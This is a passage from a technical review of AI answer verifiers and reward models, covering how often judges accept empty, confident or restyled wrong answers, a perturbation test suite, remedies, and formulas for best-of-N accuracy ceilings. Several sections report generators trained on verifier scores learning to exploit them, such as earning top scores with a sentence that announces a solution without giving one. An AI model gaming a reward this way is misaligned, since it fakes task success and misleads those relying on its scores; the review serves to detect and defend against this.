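| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 | 95.0 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | 95.7 |

A verifier's accuracy on ordinary responses barely predicts how often it accepts empty answers. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o have nearly the same accuracy, yet one accepts over four times as many empty answers as the other. All these models are at least a year old. Current ones may well accept fewer empty answers, but high accuracy on ordinary responses isn't evidence that they do.

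The rates also depend heavily on the questions. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty answers on one mixed-subject set and 28.2% on AIME problems. GPT-4o accepted 21.5% on grade-school problems but only 3.6% on AIME. A developer therefore has to run this test on questions from the actual task.

A larger judge isn't necessarily safer. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, those with 7 and 14 billion best combined a low false acceptance rate with sound verdicts on ordinary answers. The smallest model accepted even fewer empty answers, but its verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's barely more often than chance would predict. Asking for written reasoning and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's false acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

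Removing the question from the prompt had a much larger effect. On grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-72B's rate dropped from 87.6% to zero, and on MATH from 78.7% to 2.8%. On one of the general sets, it dropped only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The drops may occur because a judge given both the question and the reference partly checks whether the reference answers the question, and outputs "yes" if it does.

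Huang and colleagues used a wider range of bad answers. They paired each of about 471 mathematics problems with 13 kinds of patterned answer, including stray symbols, gibberish, markup, and bare claims that the answer is correct. They compared generative verifiers, which write out reasoning before the verdict, with discriminative ones, which return the verdict directly.

The generative verifiers did badly. A general mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 77.9% of the answers that offered an assurance instead of a solution. A specialised generative verifier, which had the best combination of precision and true-accept rate on hard ordinary cases, accepted 28.5% of these answers. The paper's main comparison gives separate rates for six kinds of pattern, and the two discriminative verifiers, both from the xVerify family, accepted at most 1.1% of any kind.

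This contrast doesn't prove that written reasoning is the cause. The same developers built both discriminative verifiers and trained them on about 190,000 examples. The Qwen judges in Zhao and colleagues' main test also gave verdicts without written reasoning. The largest still accepted two thirds of the empty answers, so leaving out the reasoning is not enough without suitable training.

Training a verifier for accuracy can also make this weakness worse. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their own small verifier, it judged ordinary answers better but accepted 35.0% of answers with a misleading opening, up from 21.7%. It accepted 10.6% of gibberish answers, down from 20.8%, but that was still enough for a model in training to find and exploit.

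### Confident tone and persuasive explanations

Generators rarely return a blank, so the more common danger at deployment is a complete, well-written, wrong answer. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs consisting of a good response and a response built to exploit a weakness. On average, the models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. In the part of the test that removed hedges from the text, one 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 21% of pairs and an 8-billion-parameter model in 40%, where guessing would give 50%. Ties count against the model in these figures, but a rate of 21% still suggests that the smaller model strongly favors confident wording.

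Some verifiers are much less sensitive to style. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They had GPT-4o reword, lengthen, shorten or reorder solutions without changing the mathematics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of two 7-billion-parameter models fell by only 0.01 to 0.04 on average.

A second experiment was less reassuring. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small generator using only the scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, a smaller sibling of one of the two models. On held-out competition problems, the generator's average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641. When GPT-4o reworded the trained generator's solutions, the average dropped to 0.472. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

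Part of the 0.169 may be a drop that rewording would cause even without training. The experiment didn't measure this by rewording the untrained generator's solutions, but the earlier tests suggest that it is a few hundredths. Most of the 57% of the gain that survived rewording must also have come from something other than right answers, because accuracy on the training problems never rose above about 4%.

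A restyling test on ordinary solutions therefore covers only the styles that GPT-4o tried. The other 7-billion-parameter model also passed this test, but when Tiwari and colleagues used that model as a reward, it gave its top score to a single sentence that announced a solution but didn't give one. A developer should repeat the test on the answers that selection or training produces.

A convincing explanation can also lead a verifier to accept a wrong answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models to judge answers with and without explanations. Nineteen undergraduates were right 83.6% of the time on MATH problems when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. With about 150 judgments in each condition, the drop could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the explanations helped.

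Explanations also became less useful to raters after preference training. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, language-model raters accepted some wrong answers to grade-school problems when they saw only the answer. After reading the explanations, the raters rejected 71.7% of these answers from a model fine-tuned on example responses, but 60.2% from the same model after further training on preferences between responses. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training made explanations of wrong answers more fluent and so removed cues that could have exposed them, but the later model's mistakes may simply have been harder to spot.

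Rewriting the explanations in a numbered, formal or simplified style made raters up to 8 points worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on grade-school problems, for all three generators tested. On competition problems, the effects were small and mixed.

### Does the verifier use the question?

A verifier should need the question to check an answer. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* by removing the question or replacing it with another before the reward model scored the candidates. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of mathematics problems for a generator with 1 billion parameters and a reward model with 8 billion that scores whole solutions.

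| What the reward model saw | Accuracy, best of 8 |
|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 32.2% |
| Solution with a different question | 24.0% |
| (One candidate, no selection) | 24.8% |

Selecting candidates with the reward model gained 10.4 points when the model was given the question and 7.4 points when the question was removed, so about 70% of the benefit remained. With the wrong question, selection was no better than taking the first candidate. Xu, Dong and colleagues conclude that reward models score whether the text is consistent, not whether the solution follows from the question.

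That conclusion seems too strong. A typical solution restates the numbers in the question, and an arithmetic error is visible without the question. The drop with a swapped question also means that the model uses the question when it has one. The serious risk is limited to solutions that misread the question and then reason consistently, which may get high scores. The study's results for 7-billion-parameter generators are less informative, because selection added only two or three points to begin with.

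Tiwari and colleagues found that verifiers can detect one kind of mismatch and miss another, so a verifier needs several tests. When they changed the numbers in the question and left the solution alone, the average score fell by 0.85 for one process reward model and 0.45 for the other. When they inserted an unfounded assumption into the solution, the scores fell by 0.78 and 0.15, respectively. For swapped questions, the paper's text and its summary statistics are inconsistent about which model did better.

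### A test suite

The tests below change one thing at a time and compare the verdict before and after. They apply to a verifier that has no reference answer.

| Test | What changes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, another style | Length, format or tone; reasoning and final answer stay | Same verdict |
| Another answer, same style | The final answer and the step behind it | Rejection, if the original was right |
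| Question removed | The verifier sees only the response | Right and wrong answers become much harder to separate |
| Question swapped | Another question of the same type | Rejection |
| Options reordered | The order of the options, with letters in the response updated | Same verdict |
| Empty answer | The whole response | Rejection |

Two of these tests have a different expected result for an answer checker. Removing or swapping the question should rarely change its verdict, because it compares the response with the reference.

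If a response to a multiple-choice question ends in option B, the question swapped in should have a different right option, or the response may be right by accident. When the program reorders the options, it must update phrases such as "the second option" as well as the letters, and leave out questions with an option like "none of the above" that depends on its position.

The restyling test is the easiest to get wrong, because a rewrite can change the facts as well as the tone. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes an experiment that has the right design for such tests but also shows this problem. Three verifiers each judged 30 false answers against the output of an archive-search system, and accepted the answer in all 90 cases. After Jeffries changed only the wording of the search output, they rejected all 90. They were right to, because the new wording added missing facts,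 for example that the 20 documents shown were the first of 4,772. The reversal is therefore not evidence that style affected the verdicts. A person should read a sample of the rewrites, including every pair with a large change in score.

The developer should also run the verifier twice on identical inputs. A language model that samples its reasoning will change some verdicts between runs, and a style effect is meaningful only if it exceeds that variation.

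### Reading the results

Suppose a developer has 300 four-option questions, each with one right and one wrong response from the generator, and runs the suite on a verifier that returns "accept" or "reject". The results below are invented, and each count is out of 300.

| Test | Applied to | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same input again | Right answers | 270 | 268 |
| Options reordered | Right answers | 270 | 267 |
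| Rewritten as short and hedged | Right answers | 270 | 198 |
| Rewritten as long and confident | Wrong answers | 60 | 135 |
| Answer changed, style kept | Right answers | 270 | 96 |
| Question swapped | Right answers | 270 | 15 |
| Question removed | Right answers | 270 | 240 |
| Question removed | Wrong answers | 60 | 66 |
| Empty answer | No original | – | 6 |

This verifier performs respectably on the generator's own responses, with a true-accept rate of 90% and a false-accept rate of 20%. The order of the options doesn't seem to matter, but the developer should confirm this by counting individual changes, since 30 lost acceptances and 27 new ones would also take the total from 270 to 267. If 15 verdicts changed after reordering and 12 changed when the verifier saw the same input again, the difference is within the verifier's normal variation between runs.

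The main problem is that style affects which answers are accepted. Short, hedged wording lowers the true-accept rate for correct answers from 90% to 66%, and long, confident wording raises the false-accept rate for wrong answers from 20% to 45%. If 30% of answers are correct, precision is 66% with the original wording. It would be 39% if the correct answers were short and hedged and the wrong ones were long and confident.

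The row with the changed answers supports the same reading. The verifier accepts 32% of them, but only 20% of ordinary wrong answers. An answer edited by hand should be easier to catch, because it no longer fits the reasoning around it. The verifier probably accepts more of these responses because they still have the style of right ones.

With the question removed, the verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. The gap between the two rates falls from 70 points to 58, so most of the verifier's evidence is in the response itself. That might be acceptable for arithmetic problems. For questions that are easy to misread, it would be worth testing the verifier on wrong answers that correctly solve a slightly different question.

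The six empty answers matter little at deployment if the generator never returns one, and a simple program could filter them out. They matter much more if the verifier supplies the reward in training.

Developers can also test for this without rewriting answers. They run best-of-N on labelled questions, then compare the length and format of the wrong answers the verifier selected with those of all wrong candidates for the same questions. If the selected answers are much longer on average, the verifier probably favours length. The comparison excludes right answers because they may differ in length for good reasons.

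### What the remedies cost

For discrete answers, the easiest way to guard against empty responses is to have a program reject any response without an option letter or a number before it reaches the verifier. Like other rule-based checkers, this program also rejects right answers in an unexpected format. A wrong letter followed by a confident assurance still gets through to the verifier.

Zhao and colleagues tried to remove the weakness through training. They started with 160,000 labelled responses that other researchers had used to train Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier. They added 20,000 responses cut off after the first sentence, which usually contains a plan but no answer, and labelled them all as incorrect.

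| Verifier | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case | Accuracy on ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Trained on the 160,000 responses | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
| Trained on those and 20,000 truncated ones | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

Most of the improvement in the average came from ordinary verifier training, and training on truncated responses removed most of the remaining errors. The training data contained none of the ten test responses, so the verifier learned something more general than a list of bad phrases. Ordinary accuracy fell by half a point, which may be noise.

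A verifier trained on many short responses labelled wrong could learn to reject short responses, which would replace one surface feature with another. The developer should therefore check that it still accepts a right answer given as a bare letter or number. Training on truncated responses also can't teach a verifier to catch an error in the middle of a full-length solution.

Gupta and Joshi note that Zhao and colleagues tested the remedy only on fixed sets of answers. They also cite a study that fine-tuned judges on meaningless answers that had fooled them. This prevented collapse during training but evidently left other weaknesses in place, since a new search still found patterns that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

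A more general remedy is to match right and wrong training answers in style. In the example with the boxes, the developer could keep 100 right and 100 wrong candidates with a box, and 100 of each without one. The box then no longer predicts correctness, so the classifier has to rely on other features. But this leaves only 400 of the 1,000 candidates. The developer could instead keep all the data and give the rarer combinations more weight, but the result would then depend heavily on a few examples.

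Matching also discards useful information. If boxed answers from the deployed generator are right more often, a verifier that ignores the box will do worse on that generator's answers than one that uses it, until the generator changes. Matching also works only for features that someone has thought of. A developer can create matches by having a language model rewrite answers in a common style, but it must rewrite both right and wrong answers, or its style will indicate which answers are right. The model may also correct a mistake without flagging it.

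The most drastic option is to show the verifier only the question and the final answer. A persuasive explanation then can't influence the verdict, and an option letter has almost no style that could. How much accuracy this loses depends on whether the verifier can solve the question itself. In Zhu and colleagues' study, language models that had to give a verdict immediately were right 55% of the time with the answer alone and 85% with the explanation. This gap is exaggerated because the sample was balanced between questions that quick verdicts got right and ones they got wrong. When the same models could write brief reasoning first, they were right 85% of the time with the answer alone and 91% with the explanation.

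So a capable verifier loses about six points on these problems when it can't see the explanation, and a weak one loses much more. The loss could be larger on hard questions, since a verifier relying on its own solution often rejects right answers. An existing reward model may also need retraining. Xu, Dong and colleagues found that scores changed most when they removed all the steps and left only the boxed answer, as one would expect from models trained on full solutions.

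Hiding the question instead makes sense for an answer checker on mathematics problems, because it sharply reduced acceptance of empty answers. Zhao and colleagues recommend it for mathematics but not for general reasoning. Even in mathematics, a checker that can't see the question can't settle cases where the match between two answers depends on it, such as 45° and $\pi/4$.

All these remedies take something away from the verifier, but adding evidence can also help. Zhu and colleagues had a model compare each solution with other solutions to the same question and rewrite the explanation to point out where they disagreed. This made right and wrong answers easier to tell apart by 2 to 8 points in all six comparisons on mathematics problems, but did not help consistently on factual questions. A pipeline that already draws several candidates has the other solutions, so it only needs to add the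 comparison and the rewriting.

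## How verifier errors limit the accuracy of the selected answer

A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can use simple arithmetic to calculate the chance that the pipeline returns a right answer. The easiest pipeline to analyse draws N candidate answers to one question, picks at random among those the verifier accepts, and abstains if the verifier accepts none. Abstentions count as failures unless otherwise noted.

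### The formula and its ceiling

Let $p$ be the chance that a candidate is right, $t$ the true-accept rate and $f$ the false-accept rate. The chance that a candidate is right and the verifier accepts it is $a = tp$. The chance that the verifier accepts a candidate, right or wrong, is $s = a + f(1-p)$.

The verifier rejects all N candidates with probability $(1-s)^N$. An accepted candidate is right with probability $a/s$, no matter how many others passed. Selected accuracy is therefore

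$$S = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

Iyengar proves this formula, along with a version for several generators. N appears only in the second factor, which approaches 1 as N grows. Selected accuracy therefore approaches $a/s$, the verifier's precision on that question, and never exceeds it.

The table works this out for $p = 0.3$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$.

| N | Coverage | Selected accuracy | Wrong answer returned | No answer |
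|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 7% | 66% |
| 4 | 76% | 64% | 17% | 19% |
| 8 | 94% | 77% | 20% | 4% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 79% | 21% | 0.1% |
| No limit | 100% | 79% | 21% | 0% |

With a single candidate, the verifier slightly lowers accuracy from the 30% that the unchecked answer would achieve. Most of the gain comes from the first eight candidates. By N = 16, at least one candidate is almost certainly right, but the pipeline still returns a wrong answer about a fifth of the time.

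The ceiling is easier to understand as odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one:

$$\frac{a/s}{1-a/s} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}.$$

Halving $f$ to 0.05 doubles the odds and raises the ceiling from 79% to 89%. Raising $t$ to 1 multiplies the odds by only 1.11 and raises the ceiling to 81%. With many candidates, reducing false acceptances therefore helps more than reducing false rejections, because there will usually be another right answer to replace one that the verifier rejects. On a harder question with $p = 0.05$, the original verifier has a ceiling of 32%.

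*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a pipeline that draws candidates one at a time and returns the first one the verifier accepts. With no limit on draws, it reaches the ceiling after $1/s$ draws on average, or 2.9 in the example. With a limit of N draws, its accuracy follows the formula above, because the first accepted candidate is as likely to be right as a random accepted one. A fixed batch of 16 wastes about 13 draws, but may return an answer sooner if the system can generate them in parallel.

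Mukherjee and colleagues express the gap between the ceiling and perfect accuracy in terms of $t - f$, a common summary of a test's quality. For a fixed acceptance rate $s$, the gap shrinks linearly as $t - f$ grows. But verifiers with the same $t - f$ usually have different acceptance rates, so $t - f$ alone is a poor basis for choosing a verifier. For example, with $p = 0.3$ and $t - f = 0.8$, the ceiling is 100% for $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0$, 79% for $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, and 68% for $t = 1$ and $f = 0.2$.

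If false acceptances are rare enough, the ceiling on accuracy hardly matters when $N$ is small. Iyengar shows that false acceptances reduce the accuracy of the selected answer by at most $N \times f$, where $N$ is the number of candidates and $f$ is the false-accept rate. With ten candidates and a false-accept rate of 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point.

### Mixed questions lower the ceiling

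The formula applies to a single question, so using the average $p$ of a whole test set overestimates accuracy. If $p$ is 0.55 on half the questions and 0.05 on the other half, the average is 0.3. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ on both halves, the ceilings are 92% and 32%. Their average is 62%, below the 79% that the formula gives for $p = 0.3$. At N = 4, selected accuracy is 51%, while the formula gives 64%.

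The returned answers also become less reliable as N grows. With one candidate per question, 79% of returned answers are right, because most accepted candidates belong to easy questions. With many candidates, the pipeline also returns an answer to every hard question, and only 62% of its answers are right. Precision measured on single candidates therefore overstates the accuracy of answers selected from many candidates.

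Stroebl and colleagues observed this on HumanEval, with the benchmark's original tests as the verifier. The share of false positives rose with the number of attempts, even though the attempts were independent. The generators solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the remaining tasks a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

A better forecast applies the formula to each question in the pilot and averages the results. For a hard question where none of eight candidates is right, $p$ could be zero or 0.05, and these values give very different results at N = 100. Iyengar handles this uncertainty by fitting a distribution of $p$ to all the pilot questions together.

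Majority vote also has a ceiling, which is the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. On MATH, with samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Iyengar finds that the accuracy of majority vote levels off near 43% while coverage reaches 98%. So on more than half of the problems, some wrong answer is more common than the right one.

### A weaker generator can't always catch up

Taking more samples from a cheap model can make up for its lower accuracy only if the ceiling set by verifier errors is high enough. If a strong model's single unchecked answer is right 40% of the time, a weak model with a ceiling of 32% will never match it, however many candidates it produces.

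Stroebl and colleagues looked for such cases among models that write code. They drew at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, and computed how often a program that passed the original tests was correct. For many of the weaker models, this figure was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so even unlimited samples would not have let them match GPT-4o.

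This limit depends on both the generator and the verifier. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, and better tests would have raised the ceiling for every model. The finding is consistent with that of Cobbe and colleagues, whose small generator with a verifier slightly outperformed a much larger model, because the ceiling in that case was evidently high enough. Before drawing more samples from a weak model, a developer can compare its estimated ceiling with the strong model's accuracy by running only a pilot for each.

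### When a wrong answer is worse than none

So far a wrong answer and an abstention have counted the same, but a program with a hidden bug can do more damage than no program. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a reward of 1 and each false positive a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, with no reward or penalty if nothing passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero, so it was better not to use the model.

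This optimum arises only because easy and hard questions are mixed, as in the example with $p = 0.55$ and $p = 0.05$. On a single question, if the penalty is $c$, returning an accepted answer is worthwhile when the verifier's precision is above $c/(1+c)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 80% for a penalty of 4. The number of candidates affects how often the pipeline returns an answer, but not whether the average answer is worth returning.

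| Penalty for a wrong answer | Best N | Average reward at best N | Average reward with no limit on N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.16 | −0.14 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |

With a penalty of 4, answers to the easy questions are still worth returning, because 92% of them are right. But the pipeline can't separate the easy questions from the hard ones, and it loses more on the hard ones than it gains on the easy ones.

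Counting acceptances can help separate easy questions from hard ones. In the example, the verifier accepts 54% of the candidates on easy questions and 14% on hard ones. A pipeline that draws ten candidates and answers only if the verifier accepts at least four would answer 89% of the easy questions and 4% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 4, its average reward would be 0.21, compared with zero for never answering. This works only if the verifier's mistakes are independent. If a hard question has one plausible wrong answer that the verifier keeps accepting, the pipeline will give that answer.

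The best number of attempts also varied between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of false positives rose slowly with the number of attempts, so the best number was much higher when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for this. Their data cover only code with human-written tests.

### Taking the highest score

Best-of-N always returns an answer. Its accuracy depends on how often the candidates with the very highest scores are correct, which can be higher or lower than the overall precision of all candidates scoring above a threshold.

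Iyengar gives a formula for scores that fall into ordered levels, such as whole numbers from 0 to 10:

$$S = \sum_b \left(R_b^N - R_{b-1}^N\right) q_b.$$

Here $q_b$ is the share of candidates at level $b$ that are correct, and $R_b$ is the probability that a candidate scores at level $b$ or below. The bracket is the probability that the highest-scoring of $N$ candidates is at level $b$. As $N$ grows, this probability approaches 1 for the top level and 0 for all others, so the accuracy of the selected answer approaches $q_b$ for the top level.

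Three invented verifiers show how much this matters. Each judges candidates that are right 30% of the time.

- The confirming verifier gives 60% of right answers a high score and all other answers the same low score.
- The screening verifier gives 60% of wrong answers a low score and all other answers the same high score.
- The flawed verifier gives 5% of wrong answers its highest score, 68% of right answers the next highest, and all other answers the same low score.

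All three have an AUC of 80%.

| N | Confirming verifier | Screening verifier | Flawed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 4 | 61% | 50% | 57% |
| 8 | 83% | 52% | 65% |
| 16 | 96% | 52% | 55% |
| 64 | 100% | 52% | 10% |

A test with two candidates per question would show no difference between the three verifiers. With N = 64 candidates, one verifier selects the right answer nearly every time, another does so about half the time, and the third does far worse than a random pick.

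Real verifiers can also do well on one task and badly on another. Iyengar selected candidates by their combined score from Weaver, which merges many weak verifiers. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 86% to 93%, compared with about 81% for a random choice among answers that language-model judges had accepted. On GPQA, the Weaver score gave about 43%, while a single judge call per candidate gave 46% to 49%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported 72% for Weaver on GPQA Diamond, but they used a newer generator and a different selection of questions, so the two results are not directly comparable.

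### What the ROC curve determines

The AUC is the area under a verifier's ROC curve, which plots its true-accept rate against its false-accept rate. The strictest thresholds, which accept almost no answers, are at the bottom left of the curve, and the most lenient are at the top right. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that best-of-N accuracy on a given question depends only on $p$ and this curve. Two verifiers with the same curve therefore give the same accuracy, even if they judge answers by different criteria.

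With two candidates, the accuracy is

$$S = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\times\text{AUC}.$$

The first term covers the case where both candidates are right. The second covers the case where only one is right, and the AUC is then the probability that the verifier selects it. This is why the three invented verifiers tie at N = 2.

With unlimited candidates, only the slope of the curve at the bottom left matters. Let $m$ be that slope, the ratio of the true-accept rate to the false-accept rate at the strictest thresholds. If the curve starts at the origin, accuracy approaches

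$$\frac{mp}{mp + 1 - p},$$

which is the ceiling $a/s$ with $m$ in place of $t/f$. For the screening verifier, $m$ is 2.5 and the limit is 52%. For the flawed verifier it is zero, because the strictest thresholds accept only wrong answers. The confirming verifier's curve rises to 60% before any wrong answer passes, and its limit is 100%.

Results at small N therefore can't reliably predict results at large N. Large batches depend on a corner of the curve that rarely affects small batches, which depend on most of the rest. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N results up to any N can fit almost equally well with a verifier whose accuracy eventually falls to zero and one whose accuracy rises to 100%.

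This is a worst case, and real curves may be more predictable, but the problem did appear in their experiments. On GSM8K, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy with few candidates and clearly different accuracy with more. Extrapolating over a short range can still work. Iyengar fitted a simple curve to six software repairs per task, and it predicted the accuracy of top-score selection with up to 16 repairs to within 1.6 points on average. A more detailed model was off by 3.3 points, and changing its assumption about the highest scores changed its error with 16 repairs from a 5-point overestimate to a 7-point underestimate.

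The safest approach is to draw at least as many candidates in the pilot as the system will use. *V-STaR* (2024), a paper on training generators and verifiers together, gives a formula that makes good use of such a pilot. Take M labelled candidates for one question, sort them from the highest score to the lowest, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the candidate in place $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average accuracy of best-of-N over all possible groups of N candidates is

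$$\frac{1}{\binom{M}{N}}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\binom{M-i}{N-1}\,y_i.$$

Each binomial coefficient in the sum counts the groups in which candidate $i$ has the top score. Suppose there are five candidates, and those ranked second and third by score are right. Of the ten possible pairs, the second candidate has the top score in three and the third in two, so best-of-2 is right 50% of the time. The formula assumes that no two scores are equal. When N is close to M, the result for each question depends on only the few highest-scoring candidates, so the pilot needs many questions.

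### When more candidates make things worse

Dorner and colleagues also show that accuracy on a single question never falls as N grows if the ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right. The curve is concave when answers with higher scores are always at least as likely to be right. The flawed verifier's curve is not concave, because its highest scores all go to wrong answers.

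Cobbe and colleagues reported an early example of such a decline, in which the accuracy of the answers their verifier selected peaked at about 400 candidates per problem. If the theorem applies to their setting, the highest-scoring solutions to at least some problems must have been correct less often than those scoring slightly lower.

Their remedy was to let several of the top-ranked candidates vote on the answer. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 candidates, and among about the top 30 of 3,200. A similar vote would help with the flawed verifier. Of 64 candidates, on average about two are wrong answers with the highest score and 13 are right answers with the next highest. The top-scoring candidate is therefore usually wrong, but a vote among the top ten is usually right. The vote fails if the verifier gives high scores to many candidates with the same wrong answer.

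The decline can be worse if the verifier acts before the answers are complete. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) used verifiers to discard unpromising partial solutions. They compared this method with plain repeated sampling by measuring coverage, which does not depend on the final selection. For single solutions to grade-school problems, a verifier that scored each step raised coverage by more than 20 points. With 32 solutions, coverage was about 5 points lower than with plain sampling. On MATH, it was nearly 30 points lower.

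In 77% to 89% of failures with a verifier trained to predict the final outcome, the verifier had discarded every partial solution that could have led to the right answer. The losses were largest on hard problems and on problems unlike the training data. The generators and verifiers were 7-billion-parameter models, but any system that discards partial solutions early runs the same risk, because later steps can't recover them.

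Threshold sampling, which Dorner and colleagues studied under the name rejection sampling, draws candidates one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a set threshold. If the ROC curve is concave, this is at least as accurate as best-of-N with the same verifier and the same average number of draws. With the confirming verifier, waiting for a high score takes 5.6 draws on average and always gives a right answer, while best-of-6 is right 74% of the time. Best-of-6 keeps drawing after a high score has appeared, and returns a low-scoring answer if none appears.

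In tests on GSM8K and MATH-500, threshold sampling performed best when the average number of candidates was small, but its advantage disappeared as that number grew. The tests stopped after 25 draws and counted an empty result as wrong. A limit on draws is necessary because the generator may never produce a good answer to a very hard question.

### When it helps to ask more judges

If one judge is unreliable, a developer may ask several and accept a candidate when most of them do. This lowers the false-accept rate if the judges' mistakes are independent, but those mistakes are often correlated.

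Let $T_1$ and $F_1$ be the true-accept and false-accept rates of a single judge call, and $T_k$ and $F_k$ those of a majority of $k$ calls. The ceiling depends on the ratio of the two rates, so Iyengar's condition follows directly: more calls lower the ceiling exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

A majority vote over many verifier calls accepts nearly every answer that passes more than half of its calls, even if the answer is wrong. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers each pass three calls in four, and the other 40% pass one in twenty. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a majority vote over many calls accepts about 60%, because the first group now almost always passes. If 90% of right answers always pass and the rest never do, extra calls don't change how many right answers are accepted. When 40% of candidate answers are right ($p = 0.4$), the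 ceiling on the selected answer's accuracy therefore falls from 56% to 50%.

The same tempting wrong answers do less harm if the verifier accepts each right answer on 60% of calls. A majority vote over many calls then accepts all the right answers instead of 60% of them, and the accuracy ceiling rises from 46% to 53%. A higher false-accept rate alone is therefore not enough reason to reject the extra calls.

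Iyengar tested the condition with verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, where each call went to a random judge.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wrong answers accepted, nine calls instead of one | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in right answers accepted | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Questions on which the ceiling fell | 61% | – |
| Questions on which the ceiling rose | – | 86% |
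| Average ceiling | 72% both times | from 57% to 64% |
| Change in selected accuracy | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 points at N = 4, +4.8 at N = 64 |

On MATH-500, many wrong answers were accepted by most of the judges, so adding more judges was wasteful. On GPQA, the judges' disagreements were more useful. A developer can tell which case applies by collecting several verdicts per candidate in the pilot and computing the two ratios.

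Even on GPQA, nine verifier calls per candidate were too many for most budgets. When each call used as much of the budget as a new candidate, always making nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best number of calls on average, and always making one scored 2.6 points below. The best number was often between one and nine.

A majority verdict also discards information, since it treats a candidate accepted by five of nine calls the same as one accepted by all nine. Ranking candidates by the number of acceptances would keep this difference without requiring more calls. The finer scores of Kwok and colleagues break ties in a similar way. But if every judge accepts a wrong answer, ranking puts it at the top.

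### A stricter threshold for a larger N

If a verifier returns scores, the developer can choose the threshold for accepting an answer. The best threshold depends on the number of candidates, N. When N is small, rejecting a correct answer is a serious error because there may be no other, but as N grows, accepting a wrong answer becomes the greater risk.

For example, a verifier might have $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ at a lenient threshold, and $t = 0.5$ and $f = 0.01$ at a strict one. The table shows the accuracy of the selected answer at each threshold when $p = 0.3$.

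| N | No verifier | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 15% |
| 4 | 30% | 64% | 47% |
| 8 | 30% | 77% | 71% |
| 16 | 30% | 79% | 89% |
| 64 | 30% | 79% | 96% |

The two thresholds perform equally well at about ten candidates. Iyengar found the same pattern with software repairs on SWE-bench Verified, where the verifier was a language model that gave each repair a probability of being correct. With one repair per issue, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best plan was to use no verifier with one repair, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. Returning the highest-scoring repair did even better, by 4.4 points at N = 16, partly because it never abstains. That is an advantage only if a wrong repair is no worse than a missing one.

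A strict threshold helps only if the verifier still accepts right answers much more often than wrong ones. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, set thresholds so that learned reward models would accept about 1% of wrong answers to hard problems. The answers came from Llama-3.1-8B, and the problems were ones it solved less than 30% of the time. On MATH-500, a process reward model then accepted 15% of right answers, about 15 times the rate for wrong ones. On GPQA, the same model accepted only 2% of right answers, about twice the rate for wrong ones. At that ratio, the ceiling on the selected answer's accuracy would stay low however many candidates the pipeline drew, and with only a few candidates the pipeline would abstain on almost every question.

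### Dividing a budget

Money spent on verification could instead go toward more candidates, a better generator or more attempts at the questions that need them. Candidates from a second generator add less coverage if it fails on the same problems as the first. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B mostly failed on the same problems, and both failed more than 95% of the time on 38 of the 128. Mixing the two added 1.6 points of coverage, compared with about 5 if their failures had been independent.

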